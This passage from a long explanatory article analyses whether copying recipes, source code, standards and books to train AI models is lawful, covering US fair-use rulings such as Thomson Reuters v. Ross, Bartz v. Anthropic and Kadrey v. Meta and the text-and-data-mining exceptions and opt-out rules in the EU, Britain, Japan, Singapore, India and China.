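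These differences don't all help the companies that make chatbots. A chatbot can do thousands of things that a headnote can't, which makes its purpose easier to call new, but it can also repeat a headnote to a user, which Ross's tool couldn't. The creativity point is worse for them, because a novel gets more protection than a short factual sentence. Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026), written for the Copyright Alliance, takes the view stated in its title. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect litigants to test the reasoning in pending AI cases almost immediately.

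Ross asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the case in November 2026, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. Faisal reports that the court refused on 2 December and that Ross plans to petition the Supreme Court. The usual deadline is ninety days after the refusal. The Supreme Court accepts few petitions, but it has never considered fair use in AI training. Ross's lawyer, Yaira Dubin, says the ruling exposes AI developers to severe liability.

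### Building standards that have become law

Six months before it ruled against Ross, the same court sided with a company that had copied far more. ASTM International is a private organisation that publishes and sells technical standards, such as methods for testing the strength of concrete. Governments often adopt such standards by reference. For example, a city's building code may require builders to comply with a numbered ASTM standard, which then has legal force even though its text doesn't appear in the code.

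UpCodes, a business that puts building codes online, posted ten ASTM standards that had become law in this way. ASTM sued and asked the court to order their removal while the case continued. The trial judge refused, and on 7 April 2026 the Third Circuit held in *American Society for Testing and Materials v. UpCodes* that the posting was likely fair use.

The federal appeals court in Washington had reached the same result in 2023 for Public.Resource.Org, a non-profit that posts standards for free. It reasoned that the non-profit's purpose was to tell people what the law is, whereas the standards bodies wrote their texts to set out good practice for an industry. It found that copying an entire standard was reasonable where a government had adopted all of it. The standards bodies also had little proof of lost sales, although the non-profit had been posting their work for years. UpCodes prevailed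 even though it runs its site for profit, which made its claim weaker in that respect.

An order in the Third Circuit's *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH, et al v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026) gave both sides fourteen days to explain, in at most seven pages each, what effect the UpCodes decision had on the headnote appeal. Both filed on 11 May. The American National Standards Institute (2025) and six standards bodies had already filed a brief supporting Thomson Reuters.

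UpCodes published complete works, which people could read without buying them from ASTM, while Ross published none of Westlaw's text. If fair use depended mainly on how much of the owner's expression reaches the public, Ross should have won and UpCodes should have lost.

The better explanation is that UpCodes copied the law and Ross copied a private commentary on it. A builder in Philadelphia who relies on a paraphrase of a concrete test may fail an inspection, so she needs ASTM's exact words. Ross already had the exact words of the law in its ten million opinions. It wanted the headnotes because they saved LegalEase from having to read those opinions and frame the questions. In the bee case, the judge's paragraph about Mr. Tolliver corresponds to an adopted standard, and it was already free to use.

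The builder is also in a similar position to the archivist whose catalogue accepts only "merry". ASTM could have worded its test in many ways, but once a city adopts the standard, nobody else can state the legal requirement accurately in different words. In 2002 the federal appeals court in New Orleans treated this as a kind of merger and held, in *Veeck v. Southern Building Code Congress*, that a model building code loses copyright protection to the extent that a town enacts it. Fair use produces a similar result in the Third Circuit but leaves ASTM's copyright in place, so ASTM can still sue someone who copies its standards for another purpose.

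The two rulings also came at different stages. ASTM wanted an order before trial, so the court had to decide only who was likely to win, and better evidence of lost sales could still change the outcome. In the headnote case, the parties had already gathered their evidence, and Thomson Reuters could point to the advertisements and the law firms that switched as proof of competition, which standards bodies have struggled to find.

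UpCodes gives limited support to a developer who wants to train a model on building standards. The decision covers showing adopted standards to people who have to follow them, and the court would have to weigh training separately. Most ASTM standards never become law. An adopted standard usually has legal force only in a particular edition, so a dataset should record the edition and the law that refers to it. Explanatory notes that a publisher adds to a standard need separate analysis, because they are much closer to a Westlaw headnote than to the standard itself.

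## Is training on functional works fair use in the United States?

For companies like OpenAI, the closest precedents are two June 2025 decisions by trial judges in northern California, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. The Third Circuit's 2026 rulings, on Ross and UpCodes, did not involve chatbots. Both California judges ruled that the training was fair use, but one expected most developers to lose similar cases in future. Both cases were about books, and whether their reasoning extends to recipes and source code depends largely on an argument that developers have borrowed from older disputes over software.

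### Copying to reach what is free

The argument has five steps:

1. Copyright covers an author's expression and leaves facts, methods and the ordinary patterns of language free.
2. Training extracts only such patterns, for example that "preheat" tends to come before "oven", or that a Python function begins with `def`.
3. A computer can't find these patterns without copying whole works.
4. Nobody reads the training copies, and a model that works as intended gives its users new text.
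5. The copying therefore doesn't exploit anyone's expression, and fair use should excuse it.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, accepted a similar argument in two video game cases. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), Accolade wanted to sell games that would run on Sega's console. It bought Sega's cartridges, which held only object code, and copied that code to turn it into a form its engineers could read. The engineers worked out what the console required from a cartridge and then wrote their own games. The court thought the copying was probably fair use because Accolade had no other way to reach the unprotected functional elements. In *Sony v. Connectix* (2000), the court excused Connectix for repeatedly copying the PlayStation's built-in software while writing a program that ran PlayStation games on an ordinary computer. The program competed with Sony's console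 but contained none of Sony's code.

*Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), from the federal appeals court in New York, extended the idea from software to books. Google had scanned millions of library books so people could search for a word and see short snippets around it. The court found fair use because the tool gave people information about the books and was a poor way to read them, even though a determined user could piece together up to 16% of a book.

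Accolade wanted information inside the work, while Google wanted to report which works contained a given word. A developer that trains on the leek tart page has some of both aims, because it wants the model to learn what goes into a leek tart and how people usually write recipes.

Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, calls the principle behind these cases non-expressive use. Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, restates it for the judge in the OpenAI lawsuits, in support of neither side. He argues that technical copying is fair if it doesn't communicate the author's original expression to a new audience and doesn't significantly harm the market. This argument is easier to defend than the developers' five steps because it doesn't require showing that the patterns in a model are free of expression. It also protects a developer less if its chatbot recites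 the story of the aunt's bath, because that communicates the blogger's expression.

In their 2021 article *Fair Learning*, Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey argued that courts should ask what the copier wants from the work. They thought copying to learn facts and methods should generally be fair, even if the machine copies the whole work, but found the question much harder when a developer trains a system to write songs in a particular singer's style. Training on recipes and programs is easier to defend under this test than training on novels. Lemley later represented Meta in *Kadrey*.

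### Why the patterns may not be free

The training program treats all the blogger's words alike, so the model learns to predict "they are going to cry" the same way it learns to predict "100 g Gruyère". Training on a functional text therefore includes training on any expression in it, unless someone removes the expression first.

The U.S. Copyright Office made a broader version of this point in its 2025 training report. It rejected the argument that training is non-expressive and therefore always transformative, since models absorb how writers select and arrange their words, which is what expression consists of. It also rejected the comparison with human learning, because a student can't copy every book in the library to get an education. But it expected some training to be fair use and some not, depending on what the developer copied, from where, and what the model does.

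Developers reply that copyright has never covered style, and that every writer learns style from other people's books. That may explain why the finished model is lawful, but not why the copies made to train it are, because a person can learn from a cookbook without copying it.

### Learning in *Bartz v. Anthropic*

Anthropic trained its Claude models on books from what it called a research library. In 2021 and 2022 it downloaded more than seven million pirated books. In 2024 it hired the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project and started buying print books by the million, many of them second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. Engineers chose sets of books from the library for each model. Three authors sued over the copying. They didn't allege that Claude had ever shown a user any of their text, and Anthropic had placed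 filters between the model and the public.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that training Anthropic's models on books was fair use. He wrote that authors can't exclude anyone from using their works "for training or learning as such". He reasoned that readers may have to pay for a copy of a book, but not each time they remember it or draw on it in their own writing. The authors said the models had memorised their books almost word for word. Alsup assumed this was true but still found the training fair, because the memorised text never reached the public. He said the authors would have had a different case if it had.

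Alsup relied partly on section 102(b), which excludes methods and ideas from copyright, and treated the grammar, composition and style that a model extracts from thousands of books as unprotected. That reasoning extends easily to functional works. If a model may learn from novels how to build suspense, it may learn from recipe sites how long a custard takes to set. The reasoning is weaker when it moves from learning to copying. Anthropic admitted that it had copied the books so many times that even an estimate would be impractical, and no human reader does anything comparable. Alsup excused those copies because he thought training on so many works was reasonably necessary, and the comparison with human readers adds little to that justification.

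### Copying in *Kadrey v. Meta*

Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), another judge of the same U.S. District Court rejected the comparison. The case concerned Meta's Llama models. About two-thirds of the training data for the first two versions came from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages, and some of the rest came from GitHub, where programmers share code. Nobody in the lawsuit claimed rights in that material. The thirteen plaintiffs were authors, mostly of fiction, whose books Meta had downloaded from pirate collections known as shadow libraries. Meta had discussed spending up to $100 million on licences but found that publishers generally didn't hold the rights it needed.

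Judge Vince Chhabria agreed with Alsup that training was highly transformative. A novel entertains people, while Llama can edit an email or translate a letter, and several of the plaintiffs had used language models, in some cases to find recipes. But he didn't accept that a model, which learns by predicting words, learns as a person does. A teacher who copies a book for a student helps one person write, while Meta was building a tool that anyone could use to produce unlimited text.

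Meta also argued that it had copied the books only for their "functional elements", and cited *Sega* and *Connectix*. Chhabria rejected this because models learn from word order, word choice, grammar and syntax, which are how people express ideas. Google's search tool would have worked just as well on books full of gibberish, but a language model needs good writing.

This is the most direct judicial answer to the second step of the developers' argument, and it is convincing for novels but less so for code. A program is a good training example mainly because it is correct and efficient, and courts filter out those qualities before they compare two programs. Gibberish code would be a bad training example because it wouldn't run, which has little to do with how its author wrote.

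Chhabria's larger disagreement with Alsup was about market harm. Alsup had compared authors' complaints about a flood of competing books to complaints about teaching schoolchildren to write. Chhabria called the analogy inapt. He thought a model that can produce endless competing works may harm the market for the originals even if none of its outputs infringes, a theory known as market dilution. He also thought relatively functional writing, such as gardening books, was more exposed than most novels.

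Meta still won, because the authors had produced almost no evidence of dilution. They hadn't shown that Llama could write competing books, which of their books would lose sales, or how large the losses would be. They also hadn't compared Llama with a model not trained on copyrighted books. Nothing in the two rulings, including Chhabria's prediction that other authors will often win, is binding even on his own court.

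### The Justice Department's statement

The Copyright Office supported the dilution theory in its 2025 report, but the Justice Department has since opposed it. On 1 September 2026, the department filed a statement of interest, a brief the government may submit in a case it isn't part of, in the lawsuits against OpenAI in New York. *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) reports that the department called dilution "deeply flawed". The department argued that a judge should assess training separately from what the model later produces, and that works in the same genre cause no relevant harm unless they are substantially similar to the originals. It also warned that licence fees would leave only the largest companies able to train models.

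*U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* (Albanese, 2026) quotes the department's claim that "paid licensing" would put American companies at a disadvantage. This is as much an argument for Congress as for a judge. Judge Chhabria had already rejected a similar argument, reasoning that companies expecting to make billions or trillions of dollars from AI products would find a way to pay.

To show that training has a new purpose, the department pointed to what a model does for its users, such as editing emails and writing skits, but it asked the judge to leave the outputs aside when measuring harm. A judge who counts the skits as a benefit could reasonably also count their effect on people who write skits. The department's stronger point is that copyright protects works and doesn't protect authors from competition. That point would hold even if a judge considered training and outputs together.

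Sag (2026), in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, agrees with most of the Justice Department's statement and links it to the older cases on search engines and reverse engineering. But Sag also says the department should have explained better why licensing can't cover billions of rights, and notes that the judge is free to ignore the filing. Techdirt's *The DOJ's AI Fair Use Brief Is Correct* (2026) accepts the legal argument but says the department has no credibility. Fischer and Flynn (2026), in *Scoop*, report that the filing surprised key agencies, which makes it weaker evidence of a settled government position.

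Rights holders also dispute the law. The Copyright Alliance (2026) argues in its brief that working markets for AI training licences already exist, that *Google Books* and the reverse-engineering cases don't fit AI training, and that *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023) undermines the rulings developers rely on. In *Warhol*, the Supreme Court found that licensing Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince to a magazine served much the same purpose as the photograph it was based on. Chhabria and Alsup both applied *Warhol* and still found training transformative, so the Alliance needs other judges to read it more strictly.

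### The undecided cases

Judge Sidney Stein will decide the OpenAI cases, which include suits by *The New York Times* and the Authors Guild. The parties asked him in September 2026 to rule without a trial, and on 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works. No decision had appeared by early December.

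None had appeared in *Concord v. Anthropic* either, where music publishers accuse Anthropic of infringing copyright in the lyrics of 499 songs, both in training and in Claude's answers. Anthropic argues that a general-purpose model needed essentially all the text on the public web and that it collected the lyrics only as a byproduct (filing summarised in PayAuthors, *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text*, 2026). The same defence would apply to the leek tart page. The publishers answer that a company with no particular need for their lyrics has no excuse for copying them (PayAuthors, *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics*, 2026).

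Both sides can cite *Bartz*. Alsup wrote that fair use is weakest when the copier could have done without the work. But he also found that, because a model needs an enormous number of texts, using any one of them is about as reasonable as using another. The second point matters more for recipe sites and code, because no single page or file is necessary to a model.

Judge Eumi Lee heard the *Concord* arguments on 21 October. She seemed open to the view that training on lyrics is fair use, and said that "mash-up" lyrics might be too (Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). At another hearing she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the types of output in dispute (Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). A judge dismissed publishers' complaint over more than 20,000 other songs but let them amend it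 (Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*).

### Recipes, code and novels

The table shows how the four factors apply to three sets of training data if the developer obtained the copies lawfully and the model rarely repeats protected passages.

| Factor | Recipe sites | Public source code | Novels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | For the developer, especially if it strips out the stories | For the developer | For the developer, as in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* |
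| Nature of the work | For the developer, except for stories and photographs | For the developer | Against the developer |
| Amount copied | Probably for the developer, despite copying whole pages | Probably for the developer, despite copying whole files | For the developer, despite copying whole books |
| Market | Disputed: the losses are large, but mostly come from free material | Probably for the developer | Disputed: depends on evidence of dilution |
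| Likely result | Fair use | Fair use | Fair use under Alsup's approach, uncertain under Chhabria's |

A developer that strips the leek tart page down to the ingredients and steps before training can rely on *Sega*, because it has copied protected material only to reach unprotected material, much as Accolade did. If it keeps the passage about the aunt's bath, it is using the blogger's prose to teach the model prose, and Chhabria's objection applies. The developer then has to rely on the wider claim that training is transformative whatever the model learns. Both judges accepted that claim, so stripping the page may not change the result, but it gives the developer a second argument for fair use.

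On the market factor, many food bloggers have reported steep falls in their Google traffic, a kind of loss the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* did not have. But some of the loss comes from AI search, which a judge might treat as a separate use from training. Chhabria also said that the right comparison is with a model trained without the copyrighted works. A model trained only on stripped recipes could still tell a cook to bake the tart for 40 minutes at 180°C, so most of the blogger's lost readers would have left even if no developer had trained on her story. She could reply that the developer didn't train on stripped recipes. Ross could also have managed without the headnotes, and that counted against it.

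Public source code is the AI developer's best case of the three. Chhabria named computer code as an example of work with less protection, citing *Google v. Oracle*. A model trained on the volunteer's date converter can learn to check for leap years without learning the code's creative expression. People who publish code for free also have few sales to lose, although some sell commercial licences to the same code and could show harm. Many others mainly want credit, or want anyone who changes the code to share the changes, and those wishes carry little weight in a fair use analysis built around markets. The best-known dispute over AI coding tools, *Doe v. GitHub*, has not directly tested the fair use question. In September 2026, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of claims about the removal of copyright information, which are separate from claims of infringement by copying, according to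 PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026).

For novels, the fair use question depends on which judge is right about dilution. Alsup's approach treats large numbers of machine-written romances as ordinary competition. Under Chhabria's, a romance novelist with good sales data could win, but a famous author might not, because her readers won't accept a substitute.

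### How much the nature of the work matters

The second fair use factor, the nature of the copyrighted work, is the only one that directly concerns whether a work is functional. On its own it has had very little effect on outcomes. Anthropic and Meta both won on training although the factor counted against them, and Ross lost although Judge Bibas counted it in Ross's favour. Chhabria noted that the factor has rarely decided a case and matters less when the author has already published the work. Alsup thought its main use was to help a judge assess the other three.

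That indirect effect is larger, and it can help either side. Developers can better justify their purpose in copying functional works, because these contain more unprotected material to reach. But functional works are also easier to replace. Few readers of gardening advice care who wrote it, which is why Chhabria thought that market was at risk. Developers answer that people who turn to a substitute for a functional work mostly want its facts and methods, which an author has no right to keep scarce. If judges accept this answer, the nature of the work will matter a good deal, but they will discuss it under the market factor.

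### Bought and pirated copies

How a company obtained a copy can matter more than what the copy contains. Judge Alsup treated Anthropic's library as a separate use from training. He ruled that scanning purchased books was fair use because each digital copy replaced a paper one and was not shared outside the company. Keeping pirated books in the library was not fair use, even though Anthropic trained on some of them. He doubted that any company could justify downloading a book from a pirate site when it could have bought it, even if it immediately used the file for training and then deleted it.

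He left the damages to a trial, which never took place. American law allows up to $150,000 for each work that a defendant wilfully infringes, and Anthropic had downloaded millions of books. Although Anthropic had won the argument about training, it agreed to pay $1.5 billion, one of the largest sums in the history of copyright. A judge has given the settlement final approval (Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*).

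Chhabria was more lenient, judging Meta's downloads by their eventual purpose and finding them fair too. He thought that using a shadow library would matter if the downloads helped the pirates, for example by bringing them advertising money, but the plaintiffs had no evidence of that. He left open a separate claim that Meta had passed pieces of the books on to other users while downloading them, as file-sharing software often does. Sag also treats piracy as a question of market harm, while the Copyright Alliance wants it to weigh heavily against fair use in its own right.

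Judges Alsup and Chhabria would probably both approve if a developer bought a second-hand cookbook, scanned it for training and discarded the paper copy. If the developer instead took the book from a shadow library and kept the file, Alsup would find infringement and Chhabria probably wouldn't. The ingredient lists aren't protected by copyright, but that makes no difference because the file also contains the author's stories and photographs. Anthropic's lawyer conceded at the hearing that a research purpose doesn't entitle anyone to take whatever textbook they want, and textbooks are among the most functional books.

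Unlawful access is less often a problem for recipe pages and public code, since their owners put them online for anyone to read. The harder cases are pages behind a paywall and sites with instructions barring crawlers. wikiHow says OpenAI ignored its instructions. Neither *Bartz* nor *Kadrey* settles whether copying in these cases is closer to copying from a purchased book or from a pirated one. Sag's brief accepts that lawful access may be relevant to market harm "in appropriate circumstances".

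## Training exceptions in Europe, Britain and Asia

Outside the United States, whether copying a website for training is lawful can depend on the site's instructions to crawlers. Judges in the European Union, Britain and Japan ask whether the copying fits an exception in a statute, rather than weighing purpose, market and the nature of the work, as American judges do under fair use. Copying protected material for training is generally illegal in the EU unless such an exception applies, according to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2025).

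Under these systems it matters much less whether a work is functional. A company that saves a whole web page with a leek tart recipe also copies any story on the page, such as one about an aunt's bath. Whether an exception covers that copy depends on the same rules that would apply to a chapter of a novel. Copying a page that contains only quantities and bare steps needs no exception. Some statutes also have separate rules for computer programs.

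Suppose a developer copies 100,000 public recipe pages and 100,000 open-source files to train a commercial model. A tenth of the sites, holding a tenth of the material, carry an opt-out, which affects 10,000 pages and 10,000 files. For 7,000 of each, the opt-out is in robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a site that crawlers should not visit. For the other 3,000 of each, it is a sentence on the site, such as the leek tart blogger's footer, "Cook from this page, but do not feed it to machines."

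### The European Union's two exceptions

The EU's 2019 directive on copyright in the digital single market defines text and data mining as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information, such as patterns, trends and correlations (quoted in Szpunar, 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*). Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them, and owners cannot opt out. Article 4 lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for mining, including commercial mining, and keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. Owners can opt out of Article 4 by expressly reserving their rights, which for online material usually means a machine-readable notice.

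Only Article 4 covers computer programs, because Article 3 leaves out the rights in the Software Directive. A university could therefore copy all 100,000 recipe pages for research, even from sites that opt out, but only the 90,000 code files without an opt-out. The developer in the example could copy 90,000 of each if both kinds of opt-out count. Neither article permits publishing the copies, so a team needs another legal basis to share its dataset.

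Training a generative model is less obviously mining. The definition is broad, and adjusting weights to predict the next word is a way of extracting patterns, but critics argue that the legislators of 2019 had in mind research tools that report facts about a body of text, not systems that write competing text. Courts in the EU have so far consistently treated AI training as mining, according to Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025). The exception may still not cover everything that results. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a Munich court accepted that analysing training data is mining, but did not accept this for the lyrics memorised in the model, according to Förster (2026). The ruling is under appeal.

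### The German dispute over LAION

The fullest test of these exceptions concerns a free dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs from LAION, a German non-profit. Developers can use it to train image generators. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026) gives the court's account of how LAION made it. LAION took an American list of web addresses and captions, downloaded the pictures, and used software to check whether each caption matched its picture. It discarded the poor matches and published the links and captions of the rest, but not the pictures.

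In the second half of 2021, LAION downloaded a preview of a photograph by Robert Kneschke from a stock agency's website, whose terms prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". Kneschke sued LAION and lost twice in Hamburg. In 2024 the regional court ruled for LAION under the research exception. It suggested that the general exception would not have helped LAION, because software that understands ordinary language might have been able to read the agency's terms.

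The appeal court disagreed on that point in December 2025 and held that both exceptions applied. Kneschke could rely on the agency's reservation, but it was not machine-readable (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, *KI und Urheberrecht*, 2025). The judges also accepted that building the dataset was research, even though companies could use it, because no company had a decisive influence over LAION. In their view, an owner cannot opt out of research mining (heise online, *AI Training*).

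Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's further appeal on 3 September 2026. The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a copy, so the remaining question was whether an exception justified it. Kneschke's lawyer said LAION's comparison of pictures with captions was not mining, because mining means evaluating large amounts of data and LAION had compared one picture with one caption at a time. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a textbook example of mining (Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*). Kneschke's argument is hard to reconcile with the German statute, which defines mining as the analysis of "one or more" works.

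Preiss (2026), in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform*, reported after the hearing that the judges were poised to refer the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union. They will announce their decision on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). If they refer it, a final answer is probably more than a year away.

Even a clear win for LAION would not settle whether companies may train on opted-out works. As Open Future points out, LAION made the disputed copies to check captions, not to train a model. The closest equivalent for a recipe dataset is a team that downloads each page, uses software to check that it contains a recipe, and keeps only the link.

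### What counts as a machine-readable opt-out

The Hamburg appeal court held that software must be able to interpret a reservation well enough to skip the reserved content automatically. It judged this by the technology of 2021, when language models that can extract meaning from ordinary prose were not yet widely available. Open Future doubts that a court would reach the same conclusion on similar facts in 2025.

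Other European courts have not agreed on a standard. An Amsterdam court required in 2024 that automated systems be able to detect and process the reservation in practice. A Danish court accepted a ban on scraping in a publicly accessible web policy in 2025. The blogger's footer would pass the Danish test but would probably have failed the Hamburg one in 2021. Today it might pass both, because a company that sells a language model would struggle to argue that software can't understand an eleven-word sentence. Her wording is still a problem, because "feed it to machines" could also describe search indexing. The Hamburg judges noted that the agency's terms didn't mention mining either, so a machine would have had to infer whether they covered it.

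robots.txt is the safest form of opt-out, but it attaches to a website and not to a text. Some food bloggers have found their whole catalogues on cloned sites. If a clone has no robots.txt, a crawler that respects every opt-out it meets will still copy the blogger's story from there. The developer must have lawful access, and whether a clone that doesn't look like a pirate site meets that condition is unclear.

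Standard vocabularies for stating AI preferences would help, but there are too many of them. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, the internet's main standards body, had defined only two terms in its draft by December 2025, and its members had not agreed on either. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, and a group of mostly American publishers have each launched their own vocabularies. In October 2026, Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) still listed the lack of an agreed standard as a problem. The European Commission (2026) has pointed to AI companies that signed its code of practice and promised to respect robots.txt, and it is running a process to identify other acceptable protocols.

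Opt-outs matter more to recipe writers than to novelists. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief funded by Meta, argues that authors keep their protection under even the most liberal mining rules, because copyright still applies to what a model generates. That gives a novelist some protection, but a chatbot that repeats a recipe blogger's method in different words doesn't infringe her copyright in its output. Refusing to let developers copy her page is therefore her only real control over its use. A valid opt-out also gives her some practical control over the ingredient quantities, which she doesn't own, because a crawler can't collect them from her page without copying it. The developer can still get the quantities from someone else's leek tart recipe, or have a person read her page and write them down.

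### Like Company v. Google

The Court of Justice already has one case on generative AI. Like Company, which runs Hungarian websites, accuses Google of using its articles to train the Gemini chatbot and in the chatbot's answers. According to Rijo (2026), *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, the company relies on a separate EU right rather than copyright. That right lets press publishers control how internet services use their publications online.

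Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court before it rules, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. He recommended that the court refuse to answer the two questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained on Like Company's articles and because training is not an "online use" of them. He still gave his view that the mining exception generally permits training on protected works. He reached the same conclusion after considering the three-step test, an international rule that limits exceptions to special cases that don't conflict with a work's normal exploitation or unreasonably harm its owner. But he warned that some of his views on the hypothetical questions were provisional.

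Szpunar set two limits on training. Developers may not take material from obviously illegal sources such as shadow libraries or get around technical protection, and they must respect opt-outs. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, reports that Szpunar accepts opt-outs in robots.txt, including Google's signal for refusing AI use. Szpunar would also accept an opt-out in a site's terms if current crawlers can reliably understand it. Under that approach, the blogger's footer would probably count, and the developer should leave out all 20,000 opted-out items.

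When a chatbot retrieves an article and reuses it, Advocate General Szpunar would find a copy relevant to copyright in two situations, when the chatbot got past a paywall or similar barrier, or when its answer recognisably repeats so much of the article's wording that the reader no longer needs the original. The chatbot may repeat the article's facts, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026).

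Like Company's own example seems to fail this test. The article was about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to the lake. When asked to summarise it, Gemini described a 25-metre pool and critics' objections, neither of which was in the article.

The blogger probably couldn't use this right. It covers periodicals and regularly updated publications under a service provider's editorial control, so a cooking magazine may qualify, but a personal blog usually won't. She would rely on copyright instead, with much the same result.

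Schrepel (2026) criticizes the opinion in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counting 34 assumptions about the market, 18 of them without a source. The main one is that publishers can bargain with a company like Google, which he says no competition authority has found. His objection also applies to opt-outs, which are of little use to a site that depends on the search traffic it would lose. The judges are deliberating and have set no date for a ruling. They often follow an Advocate General's advice but don't have to.

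### Britain

Britain left the EU before it had to adopt the 2019 directive, and its exception is much narrower. Section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 lets someone with lawful access to a work copy it for computational analysis, but only for non-commercial research. Contracts can't remove this permission. A British university could analyse all 200,000 items, but it couldn't pass the copies to a company or use them to build a commercial product.

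Companies have no equivalent exception. In December 2024 the British government proposed one for commercial mining, with an opt-out similar to the European model, as its preferred option. Musicians, authors and publishers objected strongly. In its March 2026 report on copyright and AI, the government dropped that preference and chose to gather more evidence before changing the law, so section 29A still applies.

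A company that wants to train on recipe pages in Britain therefore needs licences or a way to avoid copying protected text. The functional nature of recipes helps more here than in the EU. British law allows temporary copies that are an essential part of a technical process and have no economic value of their own. A crawler might fit that rule if it extracted the ingredients and oven temperature in memory and discarded the page within seconds, but it would not if it stored whole pages and stripped them later.

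Few British cases have tested these rules, partly because developers train their models elsewhere. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, Getty dropped its training claim because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in Britain.

### Japan and Singapore

Japan has one of the broadest exceptions. Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act, in force since 2019, allows people to use a work in any way necessary for a purpose other than enjoying the thoughts or feelings expressed in it. Data analysis is a listed example. The exception covers commercial use and has no opt-out, but it doesn't apply where the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests.

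"Enjoying" a story means reading it for its content. Hardly anyone reads code for pleasure, and Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs takes the view that people enjoy a program by running it to benefit from its function. A company that trains on the archive volunteer's date converter without running it is therefore not enjoying it. If the company also ran the converter to tidy the dates in its own records, it would be enjoying the program, and Article 30-4 wouldn't cover that use.

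Under the agency's 2024 guidance on AI, the exception fails if even one of a developer's purposes is enjoyment. The agency's examples include deliberately overtraining a model so that it reproduces expression from its training data. A developer that fine-tuned a model on the blogger's posts so that it would retell her stories would lose the exception, though one that wanted it to write in her general style might not.

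The agency's main example of harm to owners is the copying of a database that its owner sells for data analysis. If one of the recipe sites sold its collection to AI developers and blocked crawlers to protect those sales, copying the collection anyway would probably be unlawful. An opt-out from a site with nothing to sell does not by itself make copying unlawful. Material from pirate sites is riskier, because a developer that knowingly uses it is more likely to be responsible if the model later produces infringing output.

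Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 has an exception for computational data analysis, which includes using works as examples to improve a computer program. Commercial developers can use it, and any contract term that excludes it is void. The blogger's footer would therefore have no effect, even if it were a contract. The developer must have lawful access to the works, which rules out getting around a paywall, and generally can't use copies that it knows infringe copyright. Whether ignoring robots.txt makes access unlawful is not settled.

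Of the exception's conditions, a dataset manager in Singapore is most likely to breach the one on sharing. The developer may give its copies to others only for verifying results or for collaborative research. It could train on all 200,000 items, but selling the cleaned dataset would fall outside the exception. It could still argue fair use, since Singapore has an open-ended defence much like the American one.

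### India and China

India has no exception for text and data mining. Section 52 of its Copyright Act permits fair dealing for a closed list of purposes, including private use and research, and training a commercial chatbot doesn't fit them easily. The Delhi High Court has been considering the question since November 2024, when the news agency ANI sued OpenAI. The judge asked whether storing ANI's material for training infringes copyright, whether using it in answers does, whether section 52 excuses either, and whether an Indian court has jurisdiction when the servers are in the United States.

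A committee appointed by India's industry ministry proposed a different solution in December 2025. Developers would get an automatic licence to train on any work they had lawfully accessed, and copyright owners couldn't refuse. In return, developers would pay a share of their revenue to a central body, which would distribute it to owners. Nasscom, the technology industry's association, dissented and wanted a mining exception instead. Parliament would have to amend the Act to introduce the scheme.

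Under the proposal, the developer in the example would pay for training data instead of respecting opt-outs. The money would be hard to divide for functional works. Paying by volume would reward recipe sites for quantities and steps that anyone may copy, while paying only for protected expression would require someone to filter millions of pages.

China's Copyright Law also has a closed list of exceptions, none of which mentions data mining. The government's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to train on data from lawful sources and to respect intellectual property. The courts have been more lenient than the statute. In 2024, a Hangzhou court held a platform liable in a case about user-made models it hosted, which generated pictures of the Japanese superhero Ultraman. But the court favoured a fairly lenient standard for training and a stricter one for outputs. One ruling on a platform's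 liability is weak support for copying 100,000 recipe pages, and Chinese courts are not bound by each other's ordinary decisions.

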